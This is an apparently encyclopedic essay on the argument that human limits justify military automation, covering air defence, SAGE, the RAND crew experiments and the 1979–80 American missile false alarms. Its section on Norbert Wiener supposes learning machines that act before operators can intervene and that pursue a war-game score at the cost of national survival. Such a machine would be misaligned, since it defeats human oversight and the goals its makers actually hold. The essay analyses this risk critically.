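# The claim that humans can no longer control complex systems, and its use to justify military automation

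## What the argument says and how it works

Military automation is the transfer to machines of work that officers, operators and analysts used to do. Since the 1940s, one of the main arguments for it, here called the capacity argument, has been that machines must take over part of command and analysis because human staff cannot keep up with the speed of weapons, the volume of sensor data and the many ways forces interact. Officers, officials and engineers have applied this argument to wartime air defence, missile warning, drone video and, in the 2020s, AI-assisted targeting.

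A radar room with four operators, each able to follow five aircraft, can track twenty at once. If the enemy sends forty, half of them go untracked, even though the operators are as fast and skilled as before. An officer who concludes from this that a computer must do the tracking is making the capacity argument.

The radar room is a small sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations, rules and machines work together, so nobody can understand or change one part alone. A new radar requires new drills for the operators, and new rules on opening fire require the display to show different things. Command and control is the work of gathering information, deciding and directing forces, together with the staffs and equipment that do it. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a study of how people supervise networked military systems, Cummings, Mitchell and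 Sheridan treat it as a sociotechnical domain, in which technology serves goals that people set.

A common model of that work is the OODA loop, which the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd devised. The operators observe (a dot appears on the screen), orient (they work out that it is probably a bomber heading for the port), decide (they choose to send fighters) and act (they give the order and watch what happens). The result changes the situation and the cycle starts again. Many readers took the model as a call for speed. The US Marine Corps, which builds its doctrine chapter *Command and Control Theory* around the loop, agrees that the side with the faster cycle gains a growing advantage. It adds that only speed relative to the enemy matters, so disrupting the enemy's command works as well as speeding up one's own.

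Machines can enter the loop at any of the four steps. Decision support is software that filters, ranks or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Where a machine can also act, a person "in the loop" must approve each action, a person "on the loop" can only interrupt it, and a person "out of the loop" takes no part. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a mode for each of the first two roles. Cummings and colleagues explain that in semi-automatic mode the operator must approve a launch, and in automatic mode the operator has about fifteen seconds to reject the computer's decision. A person's formal role can overstate their control, because an operator may approve every recommendation out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

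### The steps of the argument

Set out in full, the capacity argument runs:

1. The demands on human controllers are rising.
2. Human capacity is roughly fixed.
3. The resulting gap leads to defeat or disaster.
4. Machines can fill the gap.
5. Therefore the tasks should pass to machines.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises show only that machines can fill the gap, not that they are the only or best way to fill it. How much this omission matters depends on which kind of demand is rising. In the speed version of the argument, controllers have too little time to decide. In the volume version they have too much information to examine, and in the complexity version too many interactions to understand. People who make the argument often fail to distinguish these versions, which have quite different remedies.

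### How fixed is human capacity?

The second step has fairly good evidence behind it. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware*, a review of about a century of laboratory results, plots four basic measures against the growth of computing power. People took an average of 220 milliseconds to press a key on seeing a light, and the trend line rose by only 0.18 milliseconds a year. Reactions to a sound slowed somewhat more, though one unusually fast result from 1920 strongly influenced that trend line. The number of digits people could repeat back averaged 7.5 and barely changed. Performance also changed little on the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself.

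Some psychologists think human reactions have slowed. Madison, Woodley of Menie and Sänger (2016), in *Secular Slowing of Auditory Simple Reaction Time in Sweden (1959–1985)*, tested 7,081 people and found a slowing of 3 to 16 milliseconds across 27 birth years. Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015), in *The Victorians were still faster than us*, argue that the slowing goes back to Francis Galton's nineteenth-century measurements. Their critics attribute this apparent decline to delays in modern test equipment and to Galton's practice of keeping each person's fastest response. The dispute hardly matters for military command, because 16 milliseconds makes little difference to a decision that takes half a minute.

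Attention may have improved slightly. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023) pooled 287 samples covering 21,291 people who took the same concentration test between 1990 and 2021. Adults' scores rose a little and children's did not, but the adult trend disappeared in a statistical check less sensitive to outlying samples. The earlier findings it reviews are also mixed, with gains in general knowledge, no change in processing speed and some declines in working memory.

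*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For example, an expert typist produces two five-character words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. The estimate is about 5 for memorising binary digits, 10 for professional play of the strategy game StarCraft, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so roughly one part in a hundred million affects what a person does.

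*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as hitting another key rather than hitting the same key harder. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Command is mostly deliberate thought, so the figure still applies here despite the objection. However, a bit rate does not measure good judgement. Choosing between "fire" and "hold" takes a single bit, which is well within anyone's capacity, but the limit restricts how much evidence a person can sift before choosing.

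Cummings and Guerlain measured a limit on a task closer to the job, in an experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe. Operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Their performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly at 16, whether the tempo was low or high. Air traffic control studies found a similar limit of about 16 aircraft. The researchers caution that the results are narrow, because the saturation point shifts with the task, the training and the level of automation.

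The "decline" in human control is normally relative to demand. In the radar room, capacity stayed at twenty aircraft while the raid grew from twenty to forty, so the share under observation fell from all to half. Control can also decline in absolute terms, because operators who leave a task to machines can lose the skill to do it. Automation causes this loss, so the loss cannot have been the original reason to automate, though it can later become a reason to automate more.

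### Speed

The time available to a defender equals the range at which the radar detects the missile divided by the missile's speed. Suppose, as an illustration, that a ship's radar detects a missile at 30 kilometres and that the crew needs 45 seconds to identify it, choose a weapon and fire. (The flight time of the ship's own weapon is left out to keep the sum short.)

| Missile speed | Time available | Margin for a 45-second crew |
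|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 100 s | 55 s to spare |
| 1,000 m/s | 30 s | 15 s short |
| 2,000 m/s | 15 s | 30 s short |

Reflexes account for little of the 45 seconds, since pressing the key takes a fifth of a second. The rest is spent working out what the object is and what to do about it, and some of that work is easier to automate. Suppose 25 of the 45 seconds are calculation and 20 are human judgement. A computer that calculates instantly cuts the total to 20 seconds, which is fast enough against the 1,000 m/s missile. No computer can cut it further while a person still makes the judgement. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware* borrows this reasoning from Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that do many calculations in parallel. If the machine's part takes time Tc and the person's part Tp, speeding up the machine can make the whole task at most (Tc/Tp) + 1 times faster, which here is 2.25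 times.

Against the 2,000 m/s missile, the 20 seconds of human judgement are the only delay left to cut. Each round of automation shortens the other delays, so human judgement makes up a larger share of what remains and becomes the obvious next thing to automate, even though people are no slower than before.

Other remedies exist even here. A patrol aircraft that spots the 1,000 m/s missile at 60 kilometres doubles the warning to 60 seconds, which gives the original crew more than enough time. The captain can also decide before an attack what the crew will shoot at, or keep the ship farther from the enemy coast. Where these remedies are not enough, the speed version of the argument is hard to rebut, because extra officers cannot shorten a 20-second judgement to 15 seconds, and consulting them would probably lengthen it.

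### Volume

If reports arrive at rate a and a staff handles them at a lower rate h, the backlog after time t is (a − h)t. For example, six analysts who can each read 15 reports an hour handle 90 an hour between them. If 120 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 30 an hour and reaches 720 after a day. If the analysts read reports in the order they arrive, one that comes in at the end of that day waits eight hours, by which time a moving target has gone.

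Software that reads reports would solve this. So would adding two more analysts, which raises h to 120 and stops the backlog growing, or dropping the least useful quarter of the reports at the source, which lowers a to 90. If a rose to 1,200, the desk would need eighty analysts, and software would look much cheaper. But the case for software would then rest on cost, because eighty people could still do the reading.

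The formula also assumes that every report is equally worth reading and that the arrival rate is outside anyone's control. In practice, the armed force often sets that rate itself by choosing how many sensors to buy and who receives what they collect. *Command and Control Theory* distinguishes a "supply-push" system, which sends out information as it becomes available, from a "demand-pull" system, which delivers what a commander requests. The Marines associate the danger of overload mainly with supply-push systems. Demand-pull systems, however, never deliver important information that nobody thought to request.

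### Complexity

The complexity version of the argument can draw on a theorem by W. Ross Ashby. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he studied regulation in general, from thermostats to societies, as a game between disturbances and a regulator. He called the number of distinct possibilities on each side its "variety". The table below adapts his game to an imaginary airfield. The enemy picks a row, then the defender picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

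| Disturbance | Guns | Missiles | Optical tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low raid | held | runway hit | fuel store hit |
| High raid | fuel store hit | held | runway hit |
| Radar jamming | runway hit | fuel store hit | held |
| Decoys, then a raid | radar hit | radar hit | radar hit |

The defender can hold the airfield against any of the first three disturbances by matching the response to the threat. The decoys defeat every available response, and only a fourth response could change that. In general, Ashby proved that if a table has r disturbances and c responses, and no outcome appears twice in the same column, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below r/c. Here r/c is 4/3, so the defender must accept at least two outcomes and cannot guarantee the good one. If variety is measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety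 of responses. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby condensed to "only variety can destroy variety".

Ashby applied the law to a general in one of the book's exercises. Ten enemy divisions can each manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, ten million in all. The general's ten signallers each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they transmit 576,000 bits, under 6% of what complete regulation would require. Even with perfect intelligence, a general who dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day sends out only 360,000 bits. Ashby concluded that if a regulator's capacity is fixed, rearranging it internally cannot raise the limit, so the regulator has to choose what to control.

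The law does not prove the capacity argument, because it applies to machines exactly as it does to people. A computer with only three responses would also lose to the decoys. Ashby did see a way for a small regulator to achieve more than its own capacity allows. Twenty men cannot adjust the temperature and humidity of two thousand rooms by hand, but if they work as mechanics, they may be able to keep two thousand air-conditioners running. The extra capacity comes from the machines' designers and from the rooms, whose temperature affects the machines directly without going through a mechanic.

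In a related example, Ashby counted 1,000 bits of design work for a thermostat against 36,500 corrections over a year, a 36-fold gain. He said explicitly that the gain depends on the disturbance repeating. That condition holds for a water bath that drifts the same way every day, but an enemy looks for a disturbance to which the designers provided no response.

Some disturbances need no response. Ashby's example is the tortoise's shell, which blunts many kinds of blows without distinguishing between them, and a version of the theorem in the same book allows for surroundings that absorb variety on their own. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedic entry on the theorem, develops the point further with the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly. Concrete shelters and dispersed aircraft work similarly,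 requiring no action from the commander during a raid.

### The missing premise

The historian Martin van Creveld, whom the Marines quote at the start of *Command and Control Theory*, held that an organisation with too little information for its task has only two choices, to process more information or to redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. Automation is one way to process more, and hiring staff is another. The capacity argument tends to leave out the option of redesign.

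The Marine rifle squad is a case where reorganisation worked when demands exceeded one person's capacity. At the start of the Second World War, a squad leader directed eight men individually, and often could not do so effectively in combat. The Marines added a level of command, the fire team of four, so that the leader dealt with three teams instead of eight men. The squad then grew to thirteen.

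Redesign has drawbacks. Each added layer of command slows the flow of information. Delegating to subordinates, which the Marines generally prefer to detailed control from above, requires more training and trust. A slower pace of operations may let an enemy who does not slow down take the initiative. These drawbacks can be serious enough to make automation the better choice, but someone has to show that for the task in question. The argument lacks the premise that, for this task and in the time available, a machine would make up the shortfall with fewer drawbacks and less risk than more people, better filters, delegation or a simpler plan.

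Risk here includes the machine's own mistakes. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware* gives the combined error rate for a task in which both the computer and the person must be right as Ec + (1 − Ec)Ep, where Ec is the computer's error rate and Ep is the person's. If a tracking computer errs 10% of the time and the officer who acts on its tracks errs 5% of the time, 14.5% of engagements go wrong. The rate is lower if the officer catches some of the computer's errors, which requires that the officer has time to check and still has the habit of checking.

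## Air defence and the first doubts about human speed, 1940 to 1960

During the Second World War, anti-aircraft gunners could not hit a fast aircraft by aiming directly at it, because it had moved by the time the shell arrived. Emch, in *Air Defense for the Fleet*, describes the basic problem as pointing the barrel so that the shell and the target are in the same place at the same moment. Suppose an aircraft 3,000 metres from the gun is crossing the line of fire at 100 metres a second, and the shell averages 500 metres a second. The shell needs 6 seconds to cover that distance, and in that time the aircraft moves 600 metres. Its new position is slightly farther from the gun, so the shell needs slightly longer and the aircraft moves a little more. Allowing for this, the flight time is 6.12 seconds and the gunner must aim 612 metres ahead of the aircraft.

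Gunners could not reliably judge an aircraft's distance or speed by eye, because an empty sky has nothing to measure them against. A gunner who underestimated the speed by 10% would miss by about 60 metres. Heavy shells also carried a time fuze, which the crew set before firing, so a shell fired in the right direction could still burst too early or too late.

Anti-aircraft crews used a predictor, a mechanical or electrical calculator that continuously worked out an aircraft's future position. Operators turned handwheels to keep their telescopes on the aircraft, and the movement of the wheels gave the predictor the aircraft's rate of travel across the sky. Another instrument supplied the aircraft's range or height. The predictor then calculated the direction, elevation and fuze setting for the guns. By 1944, American batteries had a radar that could follow a target automatically and a predictor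 that could point the guns without a gunner moving them. People still identified the aircraft, chose the target, loaded the guns and decided when to fire.

Predictors generally assumed that the aircraft would hold its course and speed while the shell was in the air. A pilot who turned during those six seconds could escape, however fast or accurate the calculation was. The proximity fuze, which Emch's laboratory was founded to develop for naval guns, solved a different part of the problem. Its small radio set off the shell when it came near the aircraft, so nobody had to calculate a time setting.

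### The plotting room

A predictor dealt with one target, but the commander of a region had to follow every aircraft over it. In the United States in the early 1950s, people still did this by hand. Radar operators read positions off their screens and telephoned them to plotters, who marked them on a large board. If a mark took a minute to reach the board, a bomber flying at 250 metres a second had already moved 15 kilometres. Staff also had to work out when two radars had reported the same aircraft, and to telephone the next region when a bomber crossed the boundary.

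Lefford's *Preliminary Studies of Detection Time and Other Factors Involved in AEW Performance* measured how long a single radar operator took to notice a new target. That time rose exponentially with the number of targets already on the screen. The operator made about 10 to 12 reports a minute, which would be enough to update a dozen aircraft once a minute.

Lazarus (1952), in *Computer Control of Tactical Aircraft*, a University of Illinois report on guiding military aircraft by computer, explained why adding operators might not make up for limited human speed. The size of an operation depends on how fast each person works and on how many people can coordinate their work. If everyone in a room may need to consult everyone else, doubling the staff from six to twelve raises the number of pairs from 15 to 66. At some point, extra staff add more coordination work than capacity. The capacity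 argument usually lacks a reason why more people could not handle the load, and Lazarus made a serious attempt to supply one.

Lazarus estimated that human controllers would need at least 75 radio channels to guide 200 or 300 aircraft closely, whereas a computer could send coded instructions to all of them over a single channel. A controller would watch a display and could change anything in the computer's memory. But the Illinois group assumed the human limit and did not measure it. They chose an operation that fails because "the human links become overloaded and uncoordinated", and their first test controlled only one simulated aircraft.

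### The RAND crew experiments

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the US Air Force, measured what a manual crew could handle. The psychologists Robert Chapman, John Kennedy and William Biel and the mathematician Allen Newell built a replica of the air-defence centre at Tacoma, Washington, with partial models of three early-warning stations. The crews watched simulated air traffic on mock radar screens, which showed positions that IBM machines had computed in advance.

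The System Development Corporation (SDC) grew out of this work. Its collection *Some Documents of Historical Interest* describes the four runs. The first, from February to June 1952, used a crew of 28 college students. The second and third, in early 1953 and February 1954, used military crews and lasted about five weeks each. The fourth, in June 1954, lasted two weeks and mainly taught the method to officers from southern California. *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) gives rounder figures of about forty men and six weeks for each experiment.

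The researchers made the air traffic harder to handle as a run went on. In the 1953 run, the crew worked eight hours a day, and the problems got harder at intervals. After the exercises, the researchers told the crew how the whole centre had performed, and the crew was free to change its procedures. Chapman thought that people who wanted the centre to succeed and could see where it had failed would find better ways of working on their own.

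Chapman reports that the crews increased the load they could carry "several fold". They learned to separate important from unimportant information and found shortcuts in processing it. In the radar room described earlier, four operators could follow twenty aircraft. If forty appear and twenty-five of them are airliners that nobody needs to track, the same four operators can follow the remaining fifteen with capacity to spare, even though their eyes and hands are no faster than before.

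The claim that human capacity is roughly fixed is much weaker for crews than for individuals, because a crew can multiply its output in weeks by changing what it does. In *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (1959), Chapman and his three colleagues concluded that complex systems perform as well as people want only if designers and managers leave room for this kind of learning.

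The experiments did not establish how far crews could improve. A crew that learned to handle three times its original load might still have failed at ten times that load, and a better filing routine does not give a crew more time to respond to a fast missile. Ignoring unimportant traffic is also risky if an enemy can make a bomber look like an airliner. The problems were mostly fixed in advance, so the simulated enemy did not adapt to the crew's new habits. Chapman attributes the learning to realistic practice and to being told the results, but his summary includes no comparison crew that practised without being told its results. The historical study *Simulating Systems Expertise* adds that the psychologists had to intervene constantly in the system they were observing.

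RAND staff briefed the Air Defense Command on the 1953 results that March, and the command wanted the training for its own crews. The first contract provided $1.2 million to develop a field version and install it in one air division. The Air Force was then planning computers that would cost $11.8 million a pair.

### How SAGE worked

The computers were for the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, a network of air-defence centres designed by the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its engineers had a stronger argument for automation than the volume of traffic in any one room. In *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, a 1957 description of the system, Everett, Zraket and Bennington complain that radars, aircraft and missiles had improved while the methods for handling their data had barely changed since the Second World War. They wanted a current picture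 of the air over wide areas and rapid, accurate control of the weapons, which a well-trained crew in one room could not provide alone.

From the first radar return to the interceptor, the process ran as follows:

1. A radar detected an aircraft, and equipment at the site sent its position as digital code over a telephone line.
2. At the direction centre, a rotating magnetic drum stored the message with a record of its timing until the computer could read it, sometimes several seconds later.
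3. The computer converted the reports from different radars to a single map and calculated each aircraft's position and velocity.
4. Operators used the track, together with flight plans for expected friendly traffic, to judge whether the aircraft was hostile.
5. An operator selected the aircraft on the screen with a light gun, a hand-held pointing device, and chose a weapon from those the computer had calculated to be in range.
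6. The computer generated guidance and sent it to the interceptor or missile. According to the encyclopedia article *Semi Automatic Ground Environment*, later equipment could update the autopilots of some aircraft directly.

The fastest functions took several seconds, though new data could take minutes to affect the whole system. If an aircraft left the area, the computer passed its track to the neighbouring centre automatically.

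Everett and colleagues left officers to identify aircraft and commit weapons, because these tasks required tactical judgement. People also recognised some patterns better than the computers of the time. Popular Electronics (1956) described the system as more automatic, determining the best use of the weapons itself and directing them until the attacker was down.

The automated SAGE system needed more personnel than the manual one, with greater skill and closer teamwork, according to SDC's 1956 history. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked on air defence in each centre. SAGE also needed programmers. The program that ran a centre had 75,000 instructions. According to McMullen's official history, *The Birth of SAGE*, Lincoln Laboratory was nearly a year behind in preparing it by June 1956, partly because of a shortage of qualified people.

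The computers had capacity limits too. Under the 1953 planning rule, one centre could take data from two large radars and 22 small ones, or from six large radars and two small ones. Planners therefore divided the country into areas small enough for each computer to handle. People can use the same kind of redesign to work within their own limits.

### Bombers, then missiles

SAGE began as a defence against Soviet bombers carrying nuclear weapons. McMullen recounts that some critics expected the defences under construction in late 1950 to stop only 5 to 30% of an attack. A group of scientists who met in the summer of 1952 estimated that existing defences would stop 20% at best, and hoped to raise this to 60 to 70% with a new warning line, automatic communications and better weapons.

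General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, thought that improving air defence would achieve too little for the money. He told Congress in March 1953 that a defence able to stop 25% of attackers was already highly capable, and he preferred to spend on bombers that could strike Soviet airfields. The Soviet thermonuclear test that August appears to have ended the opposition within the administration. In October, the National Security Council approved a package of improvements, estimated to cost $20 billion over five years, that included automated data handling.

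The Army objected to the centralised control that SAGE made possible. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's anti-aircraft forces, did not want SAGE to assign targets to individual missile batteries. He warned that an enemy could jam the radars or cut the communications, leaving the batteries without a proper way to divide targets among themselves. The Air Force replied that two separate systems would waste weapons and money. In 1956, the Secretary of Defense gave SAGE control of all air-defence weapons but let the Army keep its own system, which SAGE's orders would pass through.

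By then, the Soviet Union had put its money into missiles, and the feared mass bomber raids never came, as Volmar (2019) points out in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a history of American nuclear command. SAGE could not stop a ballistic missile, which could reach the United States in about half an hour. Its centres stood above ground, where missiles could destroy them before any bombers arrived. The Air Force had planned 46 direction centres in 1953, but it built 22 and began closing some before the last one opened. The historian Paul Edwards argues that SAGE was easy to jam and succeeded mainly as industrial policy and reassurance.

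Computers calculated tracks and guided interceptors faster than people could by plotting by hand. But the military value of that speed depended on the enemy sending bombers and on the centres surviving long enough to direct the defence.

### Dividing the work

While engineers were designing SAGE, psychologists were looking for a general rule about which jobs to automate. In 1951 Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, edited a report on air traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines. His comparison became known as the Fitts list:

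| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering facts for long periods and recalling the relevant ones | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
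| Exercising judgement | |

SAGE fits this division fairly well, since the computer did the calculations and the operators at the consoles made the judgements. The list is less useful for deciding how a system should change. It compares abilities at one date, and machines have since become very good at several items in the left-hand column, especially pattern recognition. It also treats the tasks as fixed, whereas the RAND crews improved by dropping some of them, a change people would not have found by comparing abilities.

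The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a closer partnership between people and computers in his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. People would set goals, suggest hypotheses and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded his own working day and found that about 85% of his supposed thinking time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. If a computer took over that work, the person would have more time for judgement.

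Licklider had war in mind as well as science. Computer users of the time normally prepared a problem, handed it over and waited for the answer. He pointed out that a battle would be over before a commander got anything useful that way, and he thought it dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical military decision. Slayton (2020), in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, traces such ideas of partnership between humans and computers partly to SAGE, whose computers responded at once to their operators.

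Licklider accepted the speed version of the capacity argument but drew the more modest conclusion that computers should help people think faster. He expected people and computers to work together for a fairly long time, but Slayton quotes him conceding "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone".

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worked during the war on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. Like the advocates of automation, Wiener (1960) started from the fact that machines act far faster than people within their limited range. But in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he concluded that this speed could cause people to lose control of the machines.

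He first challenged the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers have put into it and therefore always remains open to human correction. Programs that learned to play checkers could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. They adjusted the importance they gave to different features of a position by comparing games they had won with games they had lost, and their tactics could surprise their programmers.

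Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but if a machine finishes its task before anyone understands its method, human criticism comes too late to matter. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but cannot react before the car hits it. He argued that, to prevent disasters, human understanding should develop "pari passu", or in step, with the machine's performance.

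Wiener argued that an off switch is not enough unless the operator knows when to use it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they no longer sense the position of their own limbs. Likewise, the operator of a fast machine may be able to stop it but lack the information that would show it needs stopping. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

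The danger was greatest in war, where Wiener expected learning machines to help decide when to launch weapons. He noted that nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so the designers would have to use war games. If a game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that when people cannot intervene once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire.

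Wiener's premise is compatible with the capacity argument. An air-defence crew can be too slow to stop a missile without a computer and also too slow to notice that the computer has chosen the wrong target. Automating the response solves the first problem but can make the second worse. How serious the second problem is depends on the machine. Nobody could check a gun predictor's arithmetic during a six-second shell flight, but its designers knew the formula and could test it beforehand. Designers can test less in advance when a machine learns new strategies.

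Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, published a reply to Wiener in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine has no will and, except when it malfunctions, only carries out its programmers' intentions. This is a fair objection to Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, but it does not answer his point about time. A machine without a will can still complete a harmful action before its operators understand it.

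Wiener's remedy was incomplete because he did not explain how to measure whether understanding was keeping pace with the machines, or what a country should do if an enemy deployed faster machines without waiting to understand them. But he rejected the assumption that using new powers sooner is always better, and he asked scientists to imagine where the full use of those powers might lead.

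## Missile warning and Soviet automated command, 1960 to the present

In 1960 nobody could reliably shoot down a ballistic missile, so the missile-warning staff had a different job from the SAGE crews. They had to determine whether an attack had begun and tell the president while there was still time to respond.

The first large missile-warning radars gave officers about 15 minutes' notice. Infrared satellites later gave the same officers 25 to 30 minutes, because they could detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive. The satellites did not end false alarms, which had begun by October 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and produced a report of a missile attack.

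### From launch to impact

As Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of American launch authority, the current sequence is roughly this:

1. Satellites detect a launch almost at once. Ground stations send the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian warning organisation, to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the Pentagon's command centre.
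2. Warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is coming. Ground radars can confirm the track of a land-based missile about ten minutes after launch.
3. Officers hold a conference call and bring in more senior people until, if the threat looks real, the president joins.
4. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on prepared strike options. The president can choose one, ask for a different one or wait.
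5. The president proves his identity with a code card. The Pentagon can then send the order in about a minute, and launch crews compare its codes with those in their safes.

Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, puts a missile's flight time at 30 minutes from the other side of the world and 15 minutes from a submarine near the coast. He estimates that all 400 American land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order. Together, these figures determine how long a president could wait and still launch the missiles before the first warheads arrive.

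| | Land-based attack | Submarine attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 15 min |
| Radar confirmation | about minute 10 | within minutes of launch |
| Latest launch order | minute 25 | minute 10 |
| Left after radar confirmation | about 15 min | under 10 min |

The conference, the briefing and the decision must all happen within the time shown in the last row. In an attack that used both kinds of missile, the shorter timetable would matter more, because submarine missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts before the other missiles landed.

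Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives less than 10 minutes. Blair gives six minutes or less, after a briefing that may last only 30 seconds. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three minutes at best, because establishing that the attack is real takes up so much of the half hour. The launch procedure for land-based missiles takes only about two minutes, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so most of the remaining time goes to human judgement, as it did for the ship's crew in the earlier example.

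### Launch on warning

The deadline exists because the United States wants the option of firing its silo-based missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. This option is called launch on warning or, in official American usage, launch under attack. Silos and command centres are in fixed, known locations, so an attacker can target them. During the Cold War, American planners argued that the Soviet Union would be deterred only if it knew that even a massive surprise attack could not prevent retaliation.

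Short warning times made automation attractive at every step before the decision to respond. No staff could watch the whole Earth for launches, calculate where hundreds of missiles would land and telephone the results to several headquarters in time. In the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) accepted that this work was impossible without computers and fast communications. They also stressed that trained people judged the data at every stage and that only people could order a response.

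Blair thinks the procedure nevertheless leaves a president little real choice. Officers follow checklists, everyone expects a quick order, and the president comes under pressure to give one. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, as saying that the military had in practice built a process that pushed presidents towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

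One alternative is to stop relying on missiles that must be fired quickly. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* says that most American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, which an attacker cannot destroy as it could missiles in silos, so a president could wait for the attack to land and still retaliate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that waiting would give leaders more time and reduce the risk of acting on a false alarm, though any nuclear explosion on American soil would be a catastrophe. Someone would also have to survive the attack to give the submarines orders. Blair therefore wanted to eliminate the silo missiles and spend first on protecting the command system. Like automation, his plan was meant to relieve the pressure on the person deciding, but it would do so by redesigning the forces.

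### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Warning officers regularly dealt with doubtful signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America in the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, about two a week. Four led to a higher-level "threat assessment conference", and none led to the final level, which would have included the president. If a machine had decided those 147 cases without human review and got 99% of them right, it would have reported one or two attacks that were not happening.

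On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call about the warning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him saying that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

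The alarm of 9 November 1979 was far more convincing. A simulated test attack had got into NORAD's live display, and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that it had all the signs of a full Soviet strike. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but neither the satellites nor the radars, which were working normally, detected any. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard.

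On 3 June 1980, at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, which saw no missiles, but within two minutes they had sent bomber crews to start their engines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, reports that the command's screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first alarm, and that the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 after twelve minutes and soon afterwards listed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit their targets.

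Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the crews disbelieved the data. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. The crews reached this conclusion within minutes, but the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first alarm, longer than a missile would have taken to arrive from the Soviet Union.

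The cause was a faulty 46-cent circuit in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

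Technicians added an automatic check to catch the error if it recurred. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the error recurred and the check missed it. Bomber crews started their engines again before people identified the alarm as false. NORAD then switched to a backup computer and later changed the message so that it no longer resembled an attack report.

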